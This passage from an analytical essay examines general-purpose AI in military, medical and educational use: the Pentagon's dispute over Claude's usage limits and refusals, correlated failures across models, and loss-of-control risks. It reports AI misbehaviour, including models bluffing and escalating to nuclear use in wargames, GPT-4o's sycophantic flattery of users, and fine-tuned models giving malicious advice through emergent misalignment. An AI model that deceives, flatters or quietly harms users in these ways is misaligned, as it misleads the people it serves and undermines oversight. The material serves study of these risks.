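Satellites, drones and intercepts produce more material than analysts can review. A general model can search it, translate it and draft a summary, while narrow programs are better suited to finding a particular vehicle in an image. A force can test the summaries by having analysts read the original material for a sample of them and count what the model left out or made up. Omissions deserve more attention, because an analyst can catch an invented claim by looking for its source but has no reason to look for a fact the summary left out.

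Some targeting software also uses general models. The Maven Smart System, another Palantir product, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders find and choose targets. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all Maven work had moved from Anthropic's Claude to other companies' models months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. His remarks confirm that Maven uses general language models, but not what the models do there. That matters because a model that answers questions about a map is much less dangerous than one that ranks targets.

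The evidence of use in combat is weaker. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), on the website Freedom Bunker, cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither specifies whether the model picked targets, summarised messages or filled in forms. Asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities."

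None of this is evidence that a general model can nominate targets safely. Users' preference for a faster model is weak evidence of its accuracy, because speed doesn't make an answer correct and users may never learn what was at the location.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". After talks collapsed in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws. It allows the department to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

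Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck one down as retaliation for the company's public statements and issued a permanent injunction. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand because the law in the California case concerns interference by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers interference by "any person".

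The appeals court's reasons matter to any buyer of a general model. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during a live operation. The majority found that fear reasonable and held that the company's good intentions made no difference, while the dissenting judge thought the law required hostile intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version after deployment. The majority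 accepted that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send updates.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November, and the designation upheld in September remained in force.

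The case shows a practical drawback of general models, although the judges did not rule on whether Claude was accurate enough for military work or whether either side was right about autonomous weapons. A supplier trains one model to behave acceptably across thousands of uses, and some of that training affects a customer's task in ways the customer did not choose. For example, a general model can decline a request, which a narrow tank detector cannot do. A force that uses a general model can reduce this danger by testing the model beforehand on requests like those it will receive in an operation, and by keeping a way to finish the job without it.

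Anthropic's two limits cover uses in which mistakes would be especially hard to correct. But a supplier's contract protects the public only while the customer needs that supplier, and the Pentagon found replacements within months. The Pentagon has its own directive on autonomous weapons, but can rewrite it. A limit written into law would bind every supplier and stay in force when contracts change.

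### The defence case for general systems

Defence officials have serious reasons for wanting these models. A commander who understands a situation sooner can act before the enemy does. An unnamed official told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving at "wartime speed" to deploy tools faster than its adversaries could adapt. A general model can also connect different kinds of material, such as a shipping record, a foreign-language radio broadcast and a maintenance log, which a narrow detector would never process together. Commercial laboratories replace their best models every few months, and few military teams could keep up by building their own. Michael considers the Pentagon's past reliance on a single model a mistake, partly because that model might have fallen behind. The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament",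 according to Graham.

The argument for using a general system is strongest when nobody would otherwise read the material. If analysts can read only a tenth of the messages they collect, an imperfect summary of the rest may include a warning they would have missed.

A system's speed is worth much less when a person has to check each result. Suppose an analyst takes ten minutes to check a proposed target, or 48 targets in an eight-hour shift. If a new system raises the number of proposals from 40 a day to 400, the force needs nine analysts to check them all. With only one analyst, it can keep up only by cutting each check from ten minutes to 72 seconds.

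Constant access to the best model also conflicts with testing it. Michael said the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". Test results from an old model do not carry over to its replacement, so a force that changed models monthly would need thousands of newly checked cases every month for each task. Otherwise it would be using a model with an unknown error rate, which is tolerable for writing memos but not for choosing targets.

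Stanley himself told the conference Harper reported on that the department lacks computing capacity and should make sure its models are "fit for purpose", with the right size and scope for the job. His concern was computing capacity, which is a reason to use smaller systems, but a model chosen to fit one job is also easier to test.

### Crisis advice and the simulated wars

By July 2023, the Pentagon was testing five language models on planning for a simulated conflict. Conventional software already handles the parts of planning that have clear measures of success, such as moving fuel to a port by a given day. Public evidence on how language models handle larger decisions, including whether to escalate, comes mainly from games in which they play national leaders.

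The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, copies of the same model ran eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. On each turn, a nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers sorted the actions by severity and calculated an escalation score.

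All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even from the neutral start. Escalation came in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Nations tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Some models' outputs justified attacks as a way to deter an enemy or strike first. These models are long out of date, so the study is now useful mostly for its method.

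*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw descriptions of them but no numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a harsher one, and only the side responsible was told that it was an accident.

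The models bluffed without being told to and treated nuclear weapons as an ordinary option. Full nuclear attacks on the other country were rare but did happen. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they made the opponent back down. No model chose to give way or withdraw, although some reduced the violence. Deadlines changed the results sharply. The table shows the number of wins in games between different models, calculated from Payne's percentages.

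| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

One model seemed passive in the open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons if it was otherwise going to lose at a deadline. An army that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may also have affected the results, and each model played too few games to separate the causes.

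A simulation can disprove the claim that a model always advises restraint, because one counterexample is enough. It can also show which conditions deserve a closer look. It can't show how often a model would give dangerous advice in real crises. Payne's 21 games were not a random sample of crises, because he designed the scenarios to put the players under pressure. Even if they had been, something that never happened in them could still happen in about 13% of such crises. Rivera and colleagues warn that their instructions probably affected the models' behaviour, and that their results are not strong evidence of how such systems would act in general.

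The models also played leaders rather than advisers, and neither game included a person who could reject bad advice. The games also don't show that a model would be worse than a human leader. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts given the same crisis between the United States and China. But Rivera and colleagues cite research from before chatbots became widespread in which heavily computerised wargames also led more often to nuclear use. Escalation may therefore result less from a model's generality than from the absence of people who feel how serious the decision is.

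A more useful experiment would give officers a written crisis scenario, show a model's advice to a random half of them, and compare the two groups' decisions. Some of the advice should be deliberately bad, to measure how often officers reject it. Until someone runs this experiment, a crisis staff could use a general model to look for flaws in a plan the staff has already written, but should not ask it whether to attack. Penda's clinicians followed a similar order, recording their own decisions before seeing the software's comments.

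### Keeping military and commercial models apart

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that armed forces may need models with no connection to commercial ones. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, and Signal, the maker of a private messaging app. They are concerned about the personal information in commercial training data, which developers copy from the web or buy from data brokers. Armies also use personal information to identify and follow people, so a model trained to answer office questions might help to compile a target list. Enemies can use a publicly available model too.

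Khlaaf and colleagues say current safeguards would not prevent this. Governments have concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, on how much computing power a developer uses, and on keeping a model's numerical weights secret. But outsiders can sometimes recover training data, or copy much of a model's behaviour, just by studying its answers. The army is also at risk if it adapts a commercial model, because an enemy can look for weaknesses in the public version and then try them against the military one. Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and say military systems may need to be insulated from commercial models altogether.

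The claim that personal data in commercial language models could be used for targeting is plausible but largely untested. The examples given are mostly proposals and advertisements, such as a contractor's offer to write targeting reports from public sources. A large intelligence service has better records on most people than a language model could supply, so the danger is greater with a militia or a small state that has no such records. The argument that military and public models share weaknesses is stronger, since it requires only that the two be similar enough for the same attack to work on both.

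Armies can run their own copy of a commercial model on a closed network, which helps keep secret questions and documents away from the supplier's other customers. But the copy still has whatever weaknesses it acquired in commercial training. To avoid those, an army has to build a model from different data, which costs much more and may give a worse result. The Pentagon has tried building its own models for general use, and far fewer people used them than now use the commercial ones.

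A closed copy of the general system is enough for memos and most summaries. For target detection, a separately built model is worth the expense. It costs less to build than a general system because a program that recognises missile launchers does not need to learn from billions of web pages.

### Whether military use lowers safety standards

In a later paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the rush to adopt AI is weakening the standards for dangerous technology in general. They contrast this with nuclear power, where engineers calculated the risk but elected representatives and regulators decided how much was acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found the formal study of technological risk during the Cold War. He proposed that a nuclear plant's risk should never exceed about 100 deaths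 a year per million people, and that designers should aim far lower.

Nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have substituted their own definitions of safety, and that fear of losing a race with China discourages governments from objecting. They expect the damage to spread beyond the military, because military and civilian engineering standards influence each other. If an army accepts a supplier's word instead of a measured failure rate, a hospital may find it harder to insist on a measured rate.

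Events since then support parts of this. In October 2026, 17 former national-security officials told the appeals court that no company could keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation like Anthropic's (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Edwards reports that the Pentagon is testing AI agents on parts of its process for approving software. ChatGPT and Grok's clearance for GenAI.mil concerns the security of the data they handle, so buyers elsewhere should not treat it as a test of their answers. But none of this shows that the Pentagon has lowered a particular standard for weapons, and it can use chatbots for paperwork without doing so.

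Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the measure of acceptable risk, because machines fail in different and less predictable ways than people. This is a good objection to approving a system only because it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. A system could halve the number of errors and still make a kind of error that no soldier would, such as attacking every vehicle of a certain colour. The army should therefore set a fixed limit on the worst errors and require the system to do better than current practice.

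### Patriot and Lavender

Militaries already use narrow systems that have killed the wrong people. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, uses a computer to classify approaching objects by features such as speed and flight path. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

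A British military inquiry found that the computer had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. Its settings covered such missiles from all over the world, when they should have covered only those Iraq was likely to have. The battery received no identification signal from the jet, probably because of a fault on board. Its crew lacked full communications with other units and had about a minute to decide. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had made some 41,000 flights while Iraq made nine ballistic-missile attacks. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

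The Patriot's task was narrow, but its settings did not match the place where the army was using it. Those settings were explicit rules, so investigators could identify the mismatch afterwards. With a general model, the crew would have had no more time, and investigators might have had no rule to examine.

In April 2024, the magazines *+972* and *Local Call* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to armed groups. They cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects, that a sample check had found it wrong in about 10% of cases, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.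 Khlaaf and colleagues blame Lavender and two related systems for contributing to a high civilian death toll, and note that none of the three is itself a general-purpose model.

If the officers' figures are right and the 10% error rate held throughout, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One person spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would finish in about 26 working days. The 10% figure may be too low, because the check could only compare Lavender's answers with what intelligence officers already believed. Membership of an armed group is often a matter of judgement, harder to verify than whether a photograph shows a rocket launcher, and people who are killed cannot dispute their classification.

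An army can reasonably use a narrow system that looks for a few types of military equipment in one region. It should test the system on thousands of images from that region, including friendly vehicles and the civilian vehicles that look most like targets, and repeat the test when it moves the system elsewhere. A second source that does not depend on the same sensor should confirm the target before anyone fires. When there is no time for that, as in air defence, the army should match the system's rules to the threat it actually faces and keep its own aircraft out of the danger area. No comparable test exists for a program that scores people as targets, and an army should not use such a program to choose whom to kill.

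## Checking whether many institutions would fail together

A hospital that tests a system on its own patients learns how often the system is wrong, but not whether another hospital, the backup program or the reviewer checking the answers would be wrong about the same patients. Finding out requires comparing all of their decisions on the same cases, which few institutions do.

Institutions can fail together for three main reasons. They may use the same model, so an input that causes an error at one would cause the same error at the others. They may use different models that developers trained on similar material by similar methods. Or they may depend on one supplier, whose outage, update or change of terms affects every customer.

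### What happens to the second opinion

Suppose three hospitals read the same 10,000 X-rays, and each gets 10% of them wrong. The table compares independent errors, identical errors, and a mixture in which the hospitals are all right or all wrong together on a random half of the X-rays and err independently on the rest.

| | Independent | Mixture | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
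| X-rays at least one hospital gets wrong | 2,710 | 1,855 | 1,000 |
| X-rays at least two get wrong | 280 | 640 | 1,000 |
| X-rays all three get wrong | 10 (0.1%) | 505 (5.05%) | 1,000 (10%) |

A patient who visits only one hospital faces a 10% risk of error in every column, but a second opinion is less useful when hospitals share errors. When the first hospital is wrong, a second one is right 90% of the time if their errors are independent, 45% of the time in the mixture, and never if their errors are identical. Shared errors therefore hurt patients who seek a second opinion and any institution that uses one system to check another.

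### Measuring shared failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenisation, meaning that the same people get a bad result from every decider. They measure it for *k* deciders with failure rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ:

*H* = (share of people whom all *k* deciders fail) ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)

Independent errors give an *H* of 1. In the X-ray example, the mixture gives 50.5 and identical errors give 100. The ratio can mislead when errors are rare. Three identical systems that err in 1% of cases have an *H* of 10,000, while three that err in 10% have an *H* of 100 but fail ten times as many people. An institution should therefore look at both the ratio and the share of people whom every system fails.

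The researchers used this measure to test whether shared training data leads to shared failures. They trained small models on German credit records and American census data, with a separate model for each prediction task. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from different people's records. When the models shared records, they generally failed more of the same people, while average error rates stayed almost the same. In the census data, the overlap was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed most of it.

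Products already on sale show a similar pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined three commercial systems for each of images, speech and text, using 11 datasets. In every setting, the systems were all wrong or all right more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

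Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A hospital that buys the two best models from rival suppliers may therefore find that they share more errors than it expected. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern among language-model agents in financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

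The 60% figure measures how often the models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It doesn't measure how often both were wrong, which is what a hospital needs to know about two systems reading the same X-ray. If the only possible answers are "fracture" and "no fracture", two wrong answers always match, however rarely both systems are wrong.

### Shared flaws and hard cases

Systems can also fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose half of all X-rays are easy, with a 2% error rate, and half are hard, with an 18% error rate, so the average is 10%. Three systems with nothing in common would all fail on 0.29% of the X-rays, nearly three times the 0.1% expected if every X-ray were equally hard.

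In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used, but allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. Garg worked on both studies.

This correction can also hide a real problem, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the correlation seemed to vanish because the method treated questions they all got wrong as simply hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. In the larger and more varied collection, models clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that the larger collection shows some real monoculture,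 but that nobody can yet tell whether the smaller one does.

When several models miss the same fracture, what the hospital should do depends on the cause, even though the harm to the patient is the same. If the models share a flaw, a different model may find the fracture, but if the fracture is faint on the X-ray, the patient may need another scan.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared them with a compression program. If the program can shrink two models' answers much better together than separately, the answers share patterns. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks and scored each pair's shared wrong answers, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 the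 maximum. The score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the meaning of the answers made almost no difference to the prediction.

A buyer could use this method to shortlist a second model before paying for a full test. But even the least similar pairs of models shared more failures than chance would produce. The correction for chance uses each model's overall error rate on a benchmark, so hard questions may still account for part of the score.

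### Evidence from clinics and classrooms

In medicine, the most worrying result comes from *ClinEdge* (2026), which tested seven AI systems on 32 clinical cases chosen because they were unusual. All seven failed 11 of the cases. On one hip X-ray, they all missed a second fracture. A majority chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. The researchers conclude that asking a second supplier "is not really a second opinion". That is fair for unusual cases like these, but the systems' failures may overlap less among ordinary patients.

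Combining models sometimes helps. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), groups of four models answered 100 written eye cases, ranked each other's answers without knowing which model had written them, and had one model write a final answer. The group of leading commercial models got 95.0% right, while its members averaged 90.8% on their own, so the members must have made some different mistakes. However, the comparison was with the average member, and a clinic would want to know whether the group beat its best member.

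In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Evidence is mixed on whether different models make similar marking errors. The three models that Corsi and colleagues tested erred in the same direction on most assignments. But in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), most models were consistently generous or consistently harsh, with the direction varying by model. If schools chose their own models for a national exam, a pupil's grade would depend partly on the school's choice. With a single model, every pupil would at least face the same average leniency, and the exam board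 could correct for it.

Low agreement between models is not always a good sign, because a second marker is useful only if it is accurate as well as different. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* compared the total marks that different models gave the same essays and found mostly low to moderate correlations. Those models also could not reproduce their own marks, so some of the disagreement was probably noise.

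There is less public evidence on military systems. All five models in Rivera and colleagues' war games escalated, which suggests a shared tendency, but the games had no correct answers, so they can't be used to count shared errors.

### When people compete for limited places

The best-known theory of monoculture concerns competition. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. It models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate shared one. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

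Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, two firms can hire worse people overall when both use a shared ranking than when each uses its own, even though each firm does better by using the shared ranking whatever the other does. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm to hire gets that ranking's second choice. If the second firm uses its own ranking, it gets that ranking's first choice, who is better on average. This loss can occur without a sudden fault or an unusual event.

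The result is relevant to university admissions, where institutions compete for the same applicants. It does not apply to reading X-rays, because a correct diagnosis at one hospital does not prevent a correct diagnosis at another.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics overstate the danger of a shared algorithm, which many fear will shut the same people out everywhere. If three people apply for two jobs, one goes without whether the employers use one ranking or two. With no other information about the rankings, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of being that person either way. A shared ranking may also make discrimination easier to find, since investigators can trace the results to one source.

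They also show that institutions can share a score and still benefit from independent judgements. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared score that averaged many independent estimates selected the best people, separate estimates did almost as well, and a single shared estimate did worst. They doubt whether anyone would pay to build all the separate estimates just to combine them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

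Kim and colleagues' simulations show why the number of places matters. In one, 20 employers hiring for the same job each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have had no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none, though some of them may have been poor candidates. In another simulation, with a fixed number of jobs, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when employers shared a model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

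The argument about fixed places therefore addresses the fear of exclusion better in admissions than in medicine or marking. The number of missed cancers is not fixed, and three hospitals that share a blind spot can miss cancers that separate judgements would have caught.

Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously. If everyone learns from the same record and always picks the option that looks best so far, an option with a few unlucky early results may never get another try. In their simulations, society identified the better of two options more often when people learned in separate groups. The same problem could arise in medicine if every clinic followed one model's first choice of treatment and doctors therefore stopped collecting evidence on a better alternative.

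### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

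OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

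ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A teacher, a nurse and a civil servant using GPT-4o in ChatGPT that weekend would all have received the altered version without notice. OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT, so it is not evidence that separate hospital or school products built on GPT-4o also changed. It also reports no wrong grade or treatment. But it confirms that a harmful change can pass a leading supplier's tests and reach a product's users within two days.

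OpenAI was also able to withdraw the update centrally. If 1,000 schools had each run their own copy with the same fault, some might have kept using it for months. Being able to fix every user's system at once is the best argument for sharing a model, but it depends on somebody noticing the fault. Users could recognise flattery in a conversation, but no single patient could notice a rise in missed fractures from 2% to 3%. Fixing the model also would not bring back the patients already sent home.

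A central repair can also fail if the fault has disabled the customer's equipment. An example from outside general-purpose AI is the faulty update that CrowdStrike sent out for its security software in July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals, airlines and emergency services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

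### Who sets the values

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. The weight given to each criterion affects how the finished model behaves. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, yet the update was sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Institutions therefore can't rely on reading a supplier's principles instead of testing its product.

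In a public service, these weights can affect how readily a model sends a patient to hospital, or how much weight it gives grammar over content in an essay. Medical authorities and exam boards normally make such choices, which the public can challenge. A company that trains one model for everyone makes these choices with many other customers in mind. OpenAI has acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference".

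Letting a government set the values instead would create a different problem, since ministers could influence the advice in every school and clinic through one model. The Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers, Anthropic, have already disagreed over who decides which uses are acceptable. It would be safer for the body responsible for each decision to publish its own standard, such as how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one missed fracture, and test every system against it. Publishing the standard also gives patients and students something specific to contest.

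### Whether medicine, education and defence would fail together

Each measurement above covers either a single field or general exam questions, so none shows hospitals, schools and armed forces failing together. That could happen only if all three depended on the same model or supplier, the fault affected very different tasks, and none of them had another way to work.

An outage or a broad change in behaviour, such as sycophancy, is much more likely to affect several fields at once than a narrow error. If a model misses a faint hip fracture, that is no reason to expect it to misjudge an essay. Traits that spread through fine-tuning could also affect several fields. Armed forces that run their own copy of a model on a closed network are partly protected, because a change to ChatGPT does not reach that copy unless someone installs it.

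Bommasani and colleagues came closest to testing the idea, since their measure can compare a person's results on different tasks. They adapted one shared general-purpose model to several tasks and checked whether failures overlapped. In image tasks, they expected more overlap than among models trained from scratch but found less. In text tasks, where they could compare only groups of people, the overlap was greatest when they left the shared model unchanged and trained a small classifier on top. The models were far smaller than current ones, and recognising earrings in a photograph is a very different task from choosing a treatment.

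The CrowdStrike crash is a precedent for an outage across several fields, but a shared error of judgement in medicine, education and defence is still conjecture.

Institutions in the same field can still fail together when they use narrow tools. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the same Epic sepsis model. Bommasani and colleagues report that 700 companies relied on one supplier of hiring software, HireVue, and cite research that found only 5 to 10 prominent suppliers of software for managing university enrolment, with markedly similar methods. Their clearest evidence of shared failure came from small models built for single tasks. Narrow tools do limit the spread of errors between fields, because a model built to detect sepsis cannot also mark essays.

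### What to check

An institution should first list what each consequential decision depends on:

- the underlying model and its version, including any model inside a wrapper
- the company whose computers run it
- the source of the training data, if the supplier will disclose it
- the backup and any checking tool, with the same details for each
- how much notice the supplier must give before it changes or withdraws the product

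A regulator should combine these lists, because a hospital can't tell from its own records whether every other hospital in the region uses the same model.

The institution should then measure how many of the first system's errors the second one catches. Suppose the institution runs both on 1,000 X-rays with confirmed answers, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 of the same X-rays. If both are wrong on 55, the second system catches only 45 of the first one's 100 errors. Estimating that share to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 errors by the first system. That requires 1,000 cases if it errs 10% of the time, or 10,000 if it errs 1% of the time.

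People or later medical results should supply the correct answers for this test. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to judge others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, partly because it marked their answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. Testers should also report easy and hard cases separately. If both systems fail mainly on hard cases, a specialist or a different kind of scan will probably help more than a third model. If a different model would help, the buyer may be able to find one that is just as accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people.

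The contract should keep the model version fixed and let the institution test an update before accepting it. A health service with 40 hospitals could install an update in four of them first, so that a serious fault does not reach the other 36. Urgent security repairs need a faster route, since delaying them can be more dangerous than installing them.

If a supplier's service fails 0.5% of the time, it is down for about 44 hours a year. With a second supplier that has the same failure rate and independent outages, neither would be working for only about 13 minutes a year, but that advantage disappears if both rent the same data centre. Staff should also practise working without the system, so that managers can learn how much work people can do by hand. If a clinic normally handles 400 cases a day and manages 150 in the rehearsal, 250 patients will be waiting by the end of the first day of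 an outage. The clinic should decide beforehand which patients staff will see first and where it will send the others.

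## Assessing what breadth adds to the risk of losing control

People keep control of an AI system if its behaviour stays within the use they trained it for and they can correct or stop it when it does not. Researchers have run many experiments on whether training a model for one use changes its behaviour in others. They have much less evidence on whether broad ability makes a system harder to stop, so the debate on that question still relies mostly on argument.

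### The insecure-code experiments

In February 2025 Jan Betley, of the non-profit organisation Truthful AI, and his colleagues reported that training a model to write unsafe software could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they found it by accident while testing whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training. The experiment had four steps:

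1. The researchers collected 6,000 examples, each pairing a request, such as writing a function to copy a file, with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the examples labelled the code as unsafe.
2. They fine-tuned several models on these examples. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* names GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.
3. They repeatedly asked the fine-tuned models questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what to do when bored.
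4. Another language model scored each answer for harm and for whether it made sense.

The fine-tuned models gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a small set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger one. One answer recommended expired medicine as a cure for boredom, and another suggested antifreeze muffins to a user who was fed up with their husband. The lower figure is the better estimate because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the researchers fixed the larger set in advance but chose the small set afterwards because it produced interesting behaviour.

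Comparisons with other models helped narrow down the cause. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers, and models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. In the original tests, models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes did not become misaligned either. Models trained to comply with harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the code-trained models did. So neither further training nor a weaker tendency to refuse could explain the result. The misalignment seemed to arise because the examples showed an assistant quietly harming its user.

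### Wrong advice in medicine and education

Insecure code has little to do with hospitals and schools, but later experiments trained models on bad advice about health and education. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) covered eight fields, including health, education and law. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer. They then tested every copy on the same 44 questions, most of them unrelated to its training.

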